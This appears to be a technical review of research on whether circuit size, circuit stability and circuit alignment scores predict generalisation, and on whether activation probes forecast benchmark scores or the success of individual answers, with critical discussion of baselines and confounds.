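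## Circuit size, stability and alignment as signs of generalisation

A network that solves a task with one compact circuit might perform better on unfamiliar inputs than one that relies on many special cases. Researchers have therefore measured how large a model's circuits are and how much they change across kinds of input. Model quality here means loss, task accuracy or out-of-distribution accuracy (accuracy on a kind of input absent from the model's training data).

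### Extracting a circuit

To extract a circuit, researchers choose a behaviour and collect inputs that require it, such as photos of crocodiles for a classifier that should recognise them. They ablate each component by replacing its activation with zero, its average or its value on another input, and score it by how much worse the model does. They keep the highest-scoring components as the circuit and ablate all the others. The circuit is sufficient if the model can still do the task without the others, and it is also necessary if ablating only the circuit ruins performance.

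Nobody can test every possible circuit, because each edge can be in or out and Gemma-2-2B has over 79,000 edges (Sun, 2025, *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*). Most methods instead use gradients to estimate every edge's score at once and keep the edges above a threshold, so they may not find the smallest sufficient circuit.

The threshold largely determines a circuit's size. Suppose 50 edges preserve 90% of a model's accuracy on some task, 200 edges preserve 95% and 1,000 preserve 99%. Each of these sets is a reasonable circuit for the same behaviour. Edge counts also depend on the model's design. By Sun's count, Llama-3.1-8B has over 1.5 million edges, about twice as many as Gemma-2-9B, even though Llama has fewer parameters.

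How closely a circuit matches the full model also depends on the extraction method. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested five methods on an ImageNet classifier for *Inside-Out*, a study of vision transformers. They measured how far the circuit's behaviour was from the full model's, averaged over all circuit sizes, with 0 meaning perfect agreement. Choosing edges at random scored 0.73, the weakest method 0.59 and the best 0.10.

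### Two circuit sizes for one network

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, wanted circuits that don't change when someone swaps a few of the example images. Their procedure deletes each image with a probability of 0.6, extracts a circuit from those that remain, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps a component only if there is strong statistical evidence that the extraction method would choose it more than 95% of the time. If p is the deletion probability and τ the required share of votes, the result is guaranteed to withstand this many changes to the image set, rounded down:

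log(1.5 − τ) ÷ log p

With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, this comes to 1.17, so adding, removing or replacing any one image can't change which components the procedure has definitely kept or rejected.

The certified circuits were much smaller than those from the ordinary method:

| Network and task | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, recognising ImageNet classes | 70.0% of channels | 33.6% of channels |
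| GPT-2 small, completing a sentence with the right name | 30.0% of edges | 12.9% of edges |
| GPT-2 small, a harder version of the name task | 20.0% of edges | 12.5% of edges |
| GPT-2 small, completing a span of years with a later year | 4.0% of edges | 1.0% of edges |

The ImageNet circuit shrank by 52% while the network's weights stayed the same, so the change in size can't reflect a change in the network's quality. Circuit size also depends on the task, since GPT-2's certified circuit for names was about 13 times the size of its circuit for years.

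A circuit's accuracy can also be misleading. On ImageNet, the certified circuits averaged 95% and the ordinary ones 83%, while the full network got 78%. Anani and colleagues suggest that the removed channels carried spurious or competing evidence. However, they tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit would score 100% if it labelled every image a crocodile. Judging the network by its circuits' accuracy would badly overestimate it on ImageNet-A, a set of photos that are especially hard for classifiers, where the certified circuits averaged 94% and the full network got 7%.

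### Small circuits in weight-sparse models

Training can also make circuits smaller. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model has to choose between two next tokens, such as a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they trained on–off switches, one per node, to keep the task loss at 0.15 with as few nodes as possible. A loss of 0.15 corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They fixed the activation of each switched-off node at its average. The reported circuit size is the geometric mean of the number of edges across the 20 tasks.

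The string-closing circuit has just 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects quotation marks, another records whether the mark is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string.

The researchers found smaller circuits after three different changes, each with a different effect on the model's general ability to predict code:

| Change to the model | Circuit size | Pretraining loss |
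|---|---|---|
| Sparse weights instead of dense ones, at matched loss | About 16 times smaller | About the same |
| Fewer non-zero weights, same total number of weights | Smaller | Worse |
| More weights in total, same number of non-zero weights | Smaller | Better |

A smaller circuit can therefore belong to a better model, a worse one or an equally good one. We could use circuit size to judge which model is better only if we already knew how the models differed, and then we could often predict the answer without extracting circuits. Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, so nobody would choose them for their performance.

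Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) supports the link between the two, reporting that many single non-zero weights in these models have a clear explanation, unlike those in dense models. But a circuit that is easy to explain can still be wrong. One small circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens. From this, the researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would inflate it. Both changes caused the model to make errors, and long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. The circuit's small size did not indicate these failures, which the researchers found by working out what each part did.

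There is still a theoretical reason to connect small circuits with generalisation. Jacot (2026), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, argues that training a residual network comes close to searching for the smallest circuit that fits the data. If the circuit needed for an error of ε grows in proportion to ε^(−γ), then with N training examples the test error shrinks roughly as

N^(−2/(2 + γ))

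A function that needs fewer operations (a lower γ) therefore takes less data to learn. However, Jacot's circuits consist of AND, OR and NOT operations and compute the whole function, whereas an extracted circuit is the part of a trained network that handles one behaviour. The circuit that the theory guarantees could also have as many nodes as the square of the smallest possible number. The theory doesn't imply that the model with the smallest extracted circuit will generalise best.

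### Stability across subtasks

Sun's proposal avoids choosing a circuit size. It gives every edge e a score and keeps them all:

c(e) = average loss without edge e − average loss of the full model

Sun calls this list of scores a soft circuit. To measure stability, Sun divides a task into subtasks, computes a soft circuit for each, and takes the Spearman correlation between the edge scores of each pair of subtasks. Stability is the average of these correlations, or the lowest such average if there are several ways to divide the task. The idea is that a model that has learned a general method should use the same edges for every subtask.

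The first test was addition in Gemma-2-2B. Sun divided the problems into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight. Sun counted two soft circuits as equivalent if their correlation was at least 0.6, and found about five groups. Problems with a longer first number fell into a different group from those with a longer second number, even though swapping the numbers doesn't change the sum. Accuracy also differed between a subtask and its mirror image, in some cases by more than 20%.

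The grouping depends on the threshold, since at 0.4 all 64 subtasks fall into one group. A separate plot that didn't use the threshold showed similar clusters, so the groups probably aren't just a product of the threshold. But Sun needed 1,000 test problems per subtask to confirm the accuracy gap, and those tests would have shown the gap without any circuits. The model's failures could also cause some of the instability, because each edge's score depends on how the loss changes, which may differ between problems the model can solve and problems it can't.

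The second test used phi-1.5, a small language model from Microsoft, on logical expressions such as "not (True)":

| Operators | Can parentheses change the answer? | Soft circuits with and without parentheses | Effect of parentheses on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | No | Different | Fell by 40% |
| not, and | Yes | Different | Little change |
| not, and, or | Yes | Different | Little change |

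The circuits differed in all three cases, but only the first difference coincided with a failure. Sun concludes that the right amount of stability depends on the task. This is sensible, but it makes stability hard to use as a diagnostic, because for many tasks nobody knows in advance which inputs the model should handle with the same method.

Judging whether statements about sport are plausible has no obvious subtasks, so Sun split the examples into five random groups. Asking Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to reason step by step raised their accuracy and stability. The weights stayed the same, so stability describes a model together with its prompt. Sun notes that random groups differ only by chance, so this version measures how variable the soft circuit is. None of the three tests ranked several models by stability and compared the order with their accuracy.

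The extraction method also affects how stable circuits appear. Anani and colleagues extracted circuits for the same ImageNet classes from ordinary and shifted images, then measured how many components the two circuits shared. For most shifts, certified circuits overlapped more than uncertified ones from the same network, so some of the apparent instability can come from the extraction method rather than the model.

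### The Circuit Alignment Score

Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, did rank many models. Their main dataset, PACS, has pictures of seven kinds of object in four styles: photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained each model on three styles and tested it on the fourth.

They extract one circuit for each class in each training style. They then compare circuits with a graph kernel, which measures how much structure two graphs share on a scale from 0 to 1. Their preferred kernel counts small tree-shaped patterns that occur in both. For a pair of styles, the Circuit Alignment Score is

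CAS = average same-class similarity − average cross-class similarity

Suppose a model with three classes has these similarities:

| | Dog, painting | Horse, painting | Guitar, painting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, photo | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Horse, photo | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Guitar, photo | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The three same-class similarities average 0.80 and the six others average 0.25, so the score is 0.55. The score would fall to 0.35 if the model used a very different circuit for painted horses, so that the 0.7 dropped to 0.1. It would fall to 0.43 if the dog and horse circuits became more alike, so that the 0.5 and 0.4 both rose to 0.8. A model's overall score is the average over all pairs of training styles.

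Banerjee and colleagues tested 48 models, combining four architectures, four training methods and three forms of regularisation. One training method was ordinary training, and the other three encourage a model to treat different styles alike. They also used two larger datasets, Office-Home with 65 classes and DomainNet with 345. The Spearman correlations with out-of-distribution accuracy were:

| Measure | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
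|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Alignment Score | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy on held-out images in the training styles | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| CKA | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| SVCCA | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| RSA | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

The last three measure how similar two sets of activations are, whereas the geometric measures for ranking finished models describe one set at a time. CKA compares which inputs have similar activations in each set, SVCCA finds directions in the two sets that vary together, and RSA compares the distances between activations in one set with those in the other. Banerjee and colleagues argue that such measures miss an important change, because a network can produce the same activations through a different computation. They prove that this is possible, but not that it is common in trained networks.

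The comparison also favours the circuit score because it separates same-class from cross-class pairs, while the three activation measures ignore class. Someone could calculate the same difference with CKA by comparing dog activations in photos with dog and horse activations in paintings. Without that test, we can't tell whether the improvement comes from circuits or from class labels. The paper also describes the activation measures as computed on representations of the circuits in one place and on the activations of the second-to-last layer in another.

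### The data and training behind the circuits

Extracting the circuits takes labelled images from every training style and some additional training, although Banerjee and colleagues present the score as a way to predict generalisation from a model's weights alone. Unlike several rival methods, the score doesn't need images in the new style.

The researchers start with a network pretrained on ImageNet and freeze its weights. They insert adapters, which are small two-layer networks, after at least three of its later layers, then train the adapters and a final classifier for 30 epochs. The circuits consist of adapter neurons and, in vision transformers, attention heads. To score a neuron for the class "dog", they set it to zero and measure how much the model's output for "dog" falls, averaged over images labelled as dogs. Scoring ResNet-50 this way takes 6,144 passes through the network per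 class. The score therefore can't be read directly from a downloaded model, and the researchers acknowledge the adapter training as a limitation.

Anyone with those labelled images could hold some back and measure ordinary accuracy on them. That test reached 0.73 on PACS, which makes it a much stronger baseline than CKA. Circuit scores had only a modest practical advantage in one test of model selection, with cartoons as the new style. A shortlist needed five models to include the best of the 48 when ranked by circuit score, and seven when ranked by ordinary accuracy. A forecast that combined the two measures would show how much the circuit score adds to ordinary accuracy.

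The researchers' choice of settings may also make the score look better than it is. They kept 30 neurons per layer for PACS, 60 for Office-Home and 164 for DomainNet, the values at which the correlation with out-of-distribution accuracy peaked. They argue that these are also roughly the points where adding neurons stops improving the circuit's accuracy, which someone could find without data from the new style. With the PACS setting of 30, the correlation on Office-Home would have been 0.78 instead of 0.82. On DomainNet it was 0.65 with 20 neurons and 0.70 with 40. These correlations are still higher than those for ordinary accuracy, so tuning explains only part of the advantage.

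Differences between training methods don't seem to explain the result either. They could have produced the overall correlation by themselves, because ordinary training gave low scores and low accuracy while one of the special methods gave high values of both. But among models trained by the same method, the score's ranking of architectures still correlated with accuracy at 0.89 to 0.96. Within one architecture, its ranking of combinations of training method and regularisation correlated with accuracy at 0.91 to 0.95.

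Noise could also be a problem, because circuits extracted from different images in the same style differ slightly. On PACS, these circuits differed by 0.10 on average, compared with 0.50 for circuits from different styles. The difference between styles was much larger than the noise in nearly all the models.

### Does a higher score always mean higher accuracy?

Banerjee and colleagues also offer a mathematical guarantee. Let m be the true difference between two models' average scores, σ how much that difference varies between styles, and M the number of styles sampled. The chance of putting the two models in the wrong order is at most

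σ² ÷ (M × m²)

If m and σ are both 0.1 and M is 3, the limit is 33%. It falls as M grows. However, the proof assumes the styles are independent random draws, whereas the three training styles in PACS come from a small set that the dataset's makers chose.

The "wrong order" in this formula means wrong according to the models' true average scores. To turn the formula into a guarantee about accuracy, the researchers assume that a model with higher out-of-distribution accuracy always has a higher true average score, which is the link a diagnostic has to establish. They prove a related result only for models with perfect accuracy in every style, and otherwise rely on the observed correlations. A correlation of 0.88 is evidence of a strong tendency with exceptions.

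Their own tests include a clear exception. When they changed the size of the adapters on PACS, the average score and average accuracy moved in opposite directions:

| Parameters in the adapters | Average score | Out-of-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,638,400 | 0.31 | 78.5% |
| 819,200 | 0.35 | 78.2% |
| 409,600 | 0.38 | 77.8% |
| 204,800 | 0.42 | 76.9% |
| 102,400 | 0.48 | 75.3% |

The order is exactly reversed, as it was on Office-Home and DomainNet. Banerjee and colleagues explain that small adapters can't express differences between styles, which makes their circuits look more alike than they should. The score can therefore rank models only if their adapters are the same relative size. It may have similar problems with other design choices that nobody has varied.

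### Circuits in vision transformers

In *Inside-Out*, Peng and colleagues aim to use circuits to choose, before deployment, which of many models will work best on a new kind of unlabelled data, and to detect later when a deployed model is starting to fail. They say existing measures, such as a model's confidence, are often unreliable because they are based only on its outputs.

For the second question, Peng and colleagues' Circuit Shift Score compares a model's circuit on familiar data with its circuit on new data. One version uses the rank correlation between the two sets of edge weights, much like Sun's stability. In Banerjee and colleagues' comparison of methods, it reaches 0.98 on PACS, higher than their own score. But Peng and colleagues designed it to follow one model across many test sets, so it can show which data a model handles badly but not which of two models is better.

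*Inside-Out* proposes Dependency Depth Bias for choosing between models, a measure based on the depth of the layers that a circuit depends on. Its supplement reports results for 12 PACS tasks, each with one training style and a different test style. Averaged over the tasks, the best version of the measure had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with out-of-distribution accuracy, compared with 0.88 for ordinary accuracy in the training style. The circuit measure did better on 10 of the 12 tasks, but usually by very little. It was more useful for estimating how much the models differed in out-of-distribution accuracy, since a straight-line fit explained 86% of the variance on average, compared with 77% for ordinary accuracy. RankMe's correlation ranged from −0.45 to 0.82 and was negative whenever the test images were sketches.

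Ordinary accuracy was a much stronger baseline here than in the tests by Banerjee and colleagues, where it reached 0.73 on PACS. The two studies used different models and trained them on different numbers of styles, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The range of models in *Inside-Out* probably helped every measure, because almost any sensible measure would separate the weakest networks from the strongest. Networks that started from random weights averaged only 20% on new styles, where guessing would get 14%, while those with the four strongest kinds of pretraining averaged 66–70%.

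Choosing among the stronger models is harder, and ordinary accuracy can mislead. Models pretrained on the larger version of ImageNet averaged 96.6% in their training style and 67.7% in new ones. Models that started from OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from captioned images, averaged lower in their training style (92.1%) but higher in new ones (69.5%). A circuit measure would be most useful if it could rank models like these correctly, but a correlation across the whole pool can't show whether it does. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* is more sceptical, arguing that circuit-level methods are often poor at predicting failures in real use and that measurements of the whole system are more promising.

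## Probes that forecast benchmark scores during training

Researchers compute circuit size and effective rank first and then check whether they correlate with good performance, but they can train a probe to predict performance directly. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, did this so that developers wouldn't have to run full benchmarks on every checkpoint. Their probe uses a checkpoint's activations while it processes a benchmark question to predict how likely it is to answer correctly. The average prediction over all the questions is a forecast of the benchmark score, which is the measure of model quality here.

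### Labels, probe and baselines

Most of the experiments used checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, a later model in the OLMo series, and six benchmarks: MMLU, MATH, GSM8K (easier maths problems), BBH (a collection of reasoning tasks), and HumanEval and MBPP (programming). Liu and colleagues divided each benchmark into training and test questions. They had the checkpoint answer each question eight times and used the share of correct answers as its label, so a question answered correctly six times has a label of 0.75.

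The probe is a small transformer that runs alongside the model. Each of its layers takes the output of the probe's previous layer and adds the model's activations from the matching layer, which a learned matrix W converts to the probe's size:

zₖ = layerₖ(zₖ₋₁ + Wₖhₖ)

Here hₖ is the model's activation at layer k and zₖ is the probe's state. After the last layer, the probe turns its state at the final token of the question into a number between 0 and 1. Training the probe minimises the squared difference between this number and the label.

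The researchers compared this with a linear probe, which fits a separate regression to each layer's activations and averages the results. A second baseline predicts the label from the model's loss on the question. This is a weak version of the loss baseline, because it measures how predictable one question is, whereas developers normally track loss on a large body of held-out text. The probability that the checkpoint assigns to the correct answer would be a stronger baseline.

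To compute AUROC, they counted a question as solved if at least half the answers were right. The results for the checkpoint at step 800,000 were:

| Benchmark | Test questions | Loss | Linear probe | Small transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,000 | 0.459 | 0.602 | 0.674 |
| GSM8K | 1,300 | 0.619 | 0.504 | 0.783 |
| MATH | 500 | 0.618 | 0.471 | 0.778 |
| BBH | 1,400 | 0.522 | 0.731 | 0.801 |
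| HumanEval | 64 | 0.705 | 0.597 | 0.916 |
| MBPP | 250 | 0.555 | 0.582 | 0.782 |
| Average | | 0.580 | 0.581 | 0.789 |

The small transformer did best on every benchmark, though its highest figure, for HumanEval, comes from only 64 questions.

A probe that needed retraining for every checkpoint would save no time, so the researchers also tested earlier probes on later checkpoints. A probe trained at step 200,000 had an average AUROC of 0.764 on that checkpoint and 0.751 on the last one. A probe trained at step 1,400,000 reached 0.778 on the last checkpoint, only 0.027 higher than the older probe. On the open model Apertus-8B, a probe trained at step 400,000 fell from 0.781 at that step to 0.743 at step 2,627,000. Liu and colleagues conclude that the relationship between activations and correctness depends little on the model's particular weights.

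### The time saved, and testing on fewer questions

Running the benchmarks on one OLMo-3 checkpoint took about 47 minutes, while running the probe took about 3. But generating answers to the training questions first took 5.9 hours, and training the probe took another 2.5, so a developer would have to evaluate at least 12 checkpoints to save any time. For a version of OLMo-3 that reasons at length before answering, the probe was 232 times as fast as the benchmarks. Its set-up took over 114 hours, but it still saved time after nine evaluations.

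A simpler way to save time is to run the ordinary test on fewer questions. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues compare the probe with testing on a random 2% of the questions. On MMLU, the estimate from the small sample was off by 3.2 percentage points and the probe's by 1.6. They report that the probe had smaller errors overall. But 2% is only about 280 questions from MMLU, 10 from MATH and one from HumanEval.

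Setting up and running the probe takes long enough to test the model on a much larger sample of questions. The researchers got 2% by assuming 50 evaluations and dividing the time spent answering the training questions by 50. But those answers took 5.9 hours, while a full test takes only 0.78 hours. With setup time spread over 50 evaluations, the probe takes about 0.22 hours per checkpoint, enough to test the model on 28% of the questions. On MMLU, that would be about 3,900 questions, with a standard error of at most 0.8 points.

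Sampling would therefore probably have estimated MMLU scores more accurately than the probe in the same time. If all questions take about the same time, a developer could run the five smaller benchmarks in full and still test about 1,400 MMLU questions, which would give a standard error of at most 1.4 points. The probe compares better with sampling when developers evaluate more often. Over 500 evaluations, a sample that took as long as the probe would include only about 9% of the questions.

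### Ranking questions and measuring the model

AUROC measures how well the probe ranks questions for one checkpoint. A developer who wants to know whether training is going well needs the average score, and a probe can get the ranking right while getting the average wrong. Liu and colleagues tested this by damaging the checkpoint at step 800,000. They added random noise to every weight, at 10% or 20% of the weights' typical size, and ran both the benchmarks and the probe:

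| Checkpoint | True average | Predicted average | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.498 | 0.516 | 0.789 |
| 10% noise | 0.459 | 0.504 | 0.776 |
| 20% noise | 0.292 | 0.456 | 0.760 |

With the stronger noise, the true average fell by 20.5 points to 29%, but the predicted average fell by only 6.0 points to 46%. With the weaker noise, the true average fell by 3.9 points and the predicted average by 1.2. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the probe underestimates the damage, and recommend it as a warning sign that takes little compute and can be checked often. The prediction did fall both times, but whether a developer would notice a drop of 1.2 points depends on how much the prediction normally varies between healthy checkpoints.

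About four-fifths of the questions pooled in these averages come from MMLU, where the probe was least accurate, so it may have tracked the damage better on other benchmarks.

AUROC barely changed because it depends only on the order of the predictions. Suppose a benchmark has 100 easy questions, which a model gets right 85% of the time, and 100 hard ones, which it gets right 25% of the time. Its average score is 55%. If the model is then damaged and the rates fall to 60% and 10%, the average drops to 35%. A probe that predicts 0.85 for every easy question and 0.25 for every hard one has a perfect AUROC both times, because the model still solves the easy questions more than half the time and the hard ones less than half. But the probe's predicted average stays at 55%, which is now 20 points too high.

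The Apertus results show a similar problem during ordinary training. The mean squared error of the probe trained at step 400,000 rose from 0.080 to 0.138 by the last checkpoint, although its AUROC fell only slightly. Even a probe trained on the last checkpoint had an error of 0.109, so that checkpoint was harder to predict, but the old probe also did worse on it than the new one.

### How a probe could succeed by recognising hard questions

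A question's wording is the same at every checkpoint, and questions that are hard for one checkpoint are usually hard for the next. A probe that had learned to recognise hard questions would therefore keep a high AUROC throughout training, even if it detected nothing about the model. This is a simpler explanation for the successful transfer between checkpoints than a stable link between activations and correctness.

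The probe's first layer takes the model's embeddings of the question's tokens, and because the probe is a transformer, it can learn to interpret the text itself. This could explain part of its large advantage over the linear probe. The probe's AUROC was 0.701 when it used only the model's first 8 layers, 0.773 with 16 and 0.789 with all 32. The deeper layers help, but they also contain a richer description of the question, so the improvement doesn't show that the probe detects what the model can do.

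The noise test shows that the probe detects more than question difficulty, because a predictor that used only the wording would have given the same average for all three checkpoints. To measure how much the probe adds, researchers could compare it with the same small transformer trained on the text alone. They could also compare it with a baseline that uses each question's score at an earlier checkpoint as the prediction for later ones.

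This second comparison matters because Liu and colleagues suggest that developers could train the probe on the benchmark questions they plan to use. They accept overfitting to those questions as long as the probe still works on later checkpoints. But such a probe could memorise how well the first checkpoint did on each question. It would then rank the questions well for later checkpoints by repeating old results, and might be even slower to reflect a change in the model.

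### Probes read before the answer

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model's activations help predict whether it will answer a question correctly, beyond what can be predicted from the question itself. They took the activations at the last token of each question, before the model had written anything. They then computed a direction, which is the difference between the average activation for questions the model went on to answer correctly and the average for the rest. A question's score is how far its activation lies along this direction.

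They compared the direction with a text classifier that had no access to the model's activations. Its input was a general-purpose numerical summary of the question's text, computed by a separate OpenAI model. The text classifier did better for five of the six models on TriviaQA, the trivia dataset on which they trained both, but the direction did better on other factual datasets. For Llama 3.3 70B, for example, the direction reached an AUROC of 0.880 on questions about which country a city is in, compared with 0.672 for the text classifier.

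The activations therefore contain information about the model's knowledge that carries over to new topics. But Liu and colleagues trained and tested their probe on questions from the same benchmarks, where the question text alone can be at least as informative as the activations. Their results are consistent with a probe that learned mostly from the questions.

The direction learned from trivia predicted success on GSM8K poorly, with AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.60. The text classifier did no better, at 0.56 to 0.60. Probes trained on GSM8K itself could predict success there, so the activations contained some useful signal, but it differed from the trivia signal. A developer therefore can't assume that a probe trained on one benchmark will work on another.

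How much the activations add also depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared probes with the best of four predictors based on the question, including its words, topic and expected difficulty. For Qwen3-1.7B on a new set of 784 questions, activations improved the accuracy of predicting whether an answer was correct by about 3 percentage points or less, which was within the noise. For Llama 3.2 3B on two established trivia datasets, the improvement was 21 to 25 points, two to six times Qwen's improvement on the same datasets.

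Greater capability is unlikely to explain this, since moving from Qwen3-1.7B to the larger Qwen3-4B changed the improvement by less than 2 points. Kazei notes that Llama 3's developers trained it to refuse questions it tended to answer confidently and wrongly, while the Qwen3 and Gemma reports describe no such training. That training may have made Llama 3's knowledge easier for a probe to detect. A probe's accuracy can therefore reflect how developers trained a model more than how capable the model is.

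### Mathematics and long reasoning

Probes trained on maths problems do work on maths problems, but less well when the model reasons for longer. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained linear probes to predict whether a model's most common answer out of five would be right. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with three levels of reasoning effort, and compared the probe with a classifier that used only the words in the question:

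| Reasoning effort | Model's accuracy | Probe's AUROC | Word classifier's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.58 |

The probe beat the word classifier at every effort level, so the activations added some information. But the probe's AUROC fell as the model's accuracy rose, so ranking the three settings by AUROC would put the least accurate first and the most accurate last. Much of what determines success at high effort happens after the model starts writing, which may be why the activations from before that point are less informative.

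A small non-linear probe did much better at high effort, with an AUROC of 0.76. This may help explain why Liu and colleagues found no such decline with their non-linear probe. Their probe averaged between 0.78 and 0.81 on the version of OLMo-3 that reasons at length, with scores above 0.91 on BBH but only 0.61 to 0.68 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. BBH combines many different tasks, so a probe could do well on it partly by recognising which task a question belongs to.

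Lugoloobi and colleagues also had ratings of how hard students found each of several thousand problems from American school competitions. Linear probes on the model's activations predicted these ratings with a Spearman correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, but predicted the model's own success rate with a correlation of only 0.40 to 0.64.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because GPT-OSS-20B's success rates come from only five answers per problem. But the correlation was only 0.64 even for the two maths models, which gave 50 answers per problem. The probes were still better than the human ratings at predicting which problems GPT-OSS-20B would fail, so they had picked up some difficulty specific to the model.

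On programming tasks, a probe's advantage depends heavily on the baseline it is compared with. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.881 for predicting whether a model's code will pass its tests, compared with 0.657 for prompt length, which is a weak measure of difficulty. In the work by Lugoloobi and colleagues, a probe on one small coding model reached 0.91, compared with 0.64 for length and 0.86 for the words in the question. For another model, the words did slightly better than the probe, at 0.83 against 0.81. On a reasoning task with known structure, *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that a difficulty baseline of four simple features beat every pre-answer probe on new kinds of problem.

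### Repeated attempts at the same question

Researchers can hold question difficulty constant by having a model attempt the same question several times. A probe that only detects difficulty can't distinguish the successful attempts from the failed ones.

In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) trained a probe to predict whether Qwen3-8B would answer a MATH problem correctly, using the model's activations after four tokens of reasoning. The probe's AUROC was 0.84 across all problems. Half of the problems were easy, and the model solved these 85% of the time. The other half were hard, and it solved these 32% of the time. The AUROC was lower within each group, at 0.77 for easy problems and 0.72 for hard ones, so some of the overall score came from telling easy problems from hard ones. Difficulty also varied within each group, which could also have raised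 the within-group scores.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, explains why such a figure can't show that the probe detects how an attempt is going. AUROC compares pairs of attempts, one right and one wrong. If λ is the share of pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem, then

AUROC = λ × (AUROC within problems) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between problems)

David had one attempt per problem, so λ was zero and the score depended only on comparisons between different problems. Bulut rebuilt the probe as closely as possible on public data with several attempts per problem. After four tokens, its overall AUROC was 0.849, close to David's, but within problems it was 0.496, no better than guessing. On 192,000 answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, a measure of problem difficulty that didn't use the reasoning scored 0.873. Bulut later designed a probe to compare attempts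 at the same problem and found a small signal, but most of it came from three problems.

The same confound is even larger for AI agents, which work through a task over many steps. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two programming tasks. An agent attempted each task ten times, solving the first nine times and the second once. A predictor that gives every attempt at the first task a 10% chance of failure, and every attempt at the second a 90% chance, has an AUROC of 0.90, even though it doesn't distinguish failed attempts from successful ones within either task.

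On about 80,000 recorded attempts at programming tasks, a predictor that used only each agent's failure rate on each task reached an AUROC of 0.945 overall and exactly 0.5 within tasks. More than 99.93% of the pairs behind the overall scores compared different tasks or different models, so comparisons within tasks hardly affected those scores.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then trained linear probes on the activations of two agents that had each attempted 500 tasks ten times. Using the first one to ten turns of an attempt, the probes averaged 0.509 within tasks for one agent and 0.513 for the other. The second agent's data ruled out a score of about 0.55 or higher, but not a weaker signal. The activations did show how long an attempt had been running and which software project it involved, sometimes almost perfectly. Three simple measures of length scored higher overall than the best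 activation probe, but also scored close to 0.5 within tasks.

Some signal remains in other settings. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, studied Ouro-RLTT, a model that passes each token through the same layers four times. The model had to decide whether a statement followed from some facts and rules. A probe predicted success with an AUROC of 0.758 from the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer. The model's confidence in the tokens it had written predicted success with an AUROC of 0.515.

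On a second set of 1,164 questions, Kirin added facts about each question to the baseline, such as the length of the proof it required. The baseline then scored 0.681 and the activations 0.683. Combining them gave 0.734, which is 0.053 above the baseline, but the uncertainty was large enough that the true improvement could have been zero.

The result was clearer for pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question. Kirin had 73 such pairs, and the probe gave the right answer the higher score in 74% of them. Question difficulty can't explain this, but a simple classifier using the words of the same 48 tokens did equally well, at 75%. In most pairs, the wrong answer came earlier, and the probe was much more accurate on those pairs than on the rest, so it may have detected that the model was answering early. The probe gave the right answer the higher score in 53% of pairs on GSM8K and 57%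 on a related model, both consistent with guessing.

### What a benchmark forecast needs

Predicting which attempt will succeed is harder than forecasting a benchmark score, which is the developer's task during training. A benchmark score is an average over questions, so it is reasonable to forecast it from question difficulty. But a question's difficulty changes as the model learns or deteriorates, so the forecast has to use each question's difficulty for the current checkpoint.

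The most relevant test would therefore keep the question fixed and vary the checkpoint. If one checkpoint answers a question correctly more often than another, the probe should give it a higher probability of being correct. The noise experiment comes closest to this test, and the probe registered less than a third of the change. A stricter test would also include failed runs, and runs with different training data that reached the same step. Within a single healthy run, later checkpoints are usually better, so a probe could do well by learning to recognise them.

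Developers could also correct the average with a small behavioural test. They would run the checkpoint on a random sample of questions, measure how far the probe was off on average, and add the difference:

corrected score = average prediction on all questions + average of (true score − prediction) on the sample

If the probe predicts a score of 46% but is on average 17 points too high on the sampled questions, the corrected score is 29%. With this correction, the probe no longer has to predict the overall score accurately. It only reduces the number of questions the developer needs to test, and the reduction is larger when the probe predicts individual questions more accurately.

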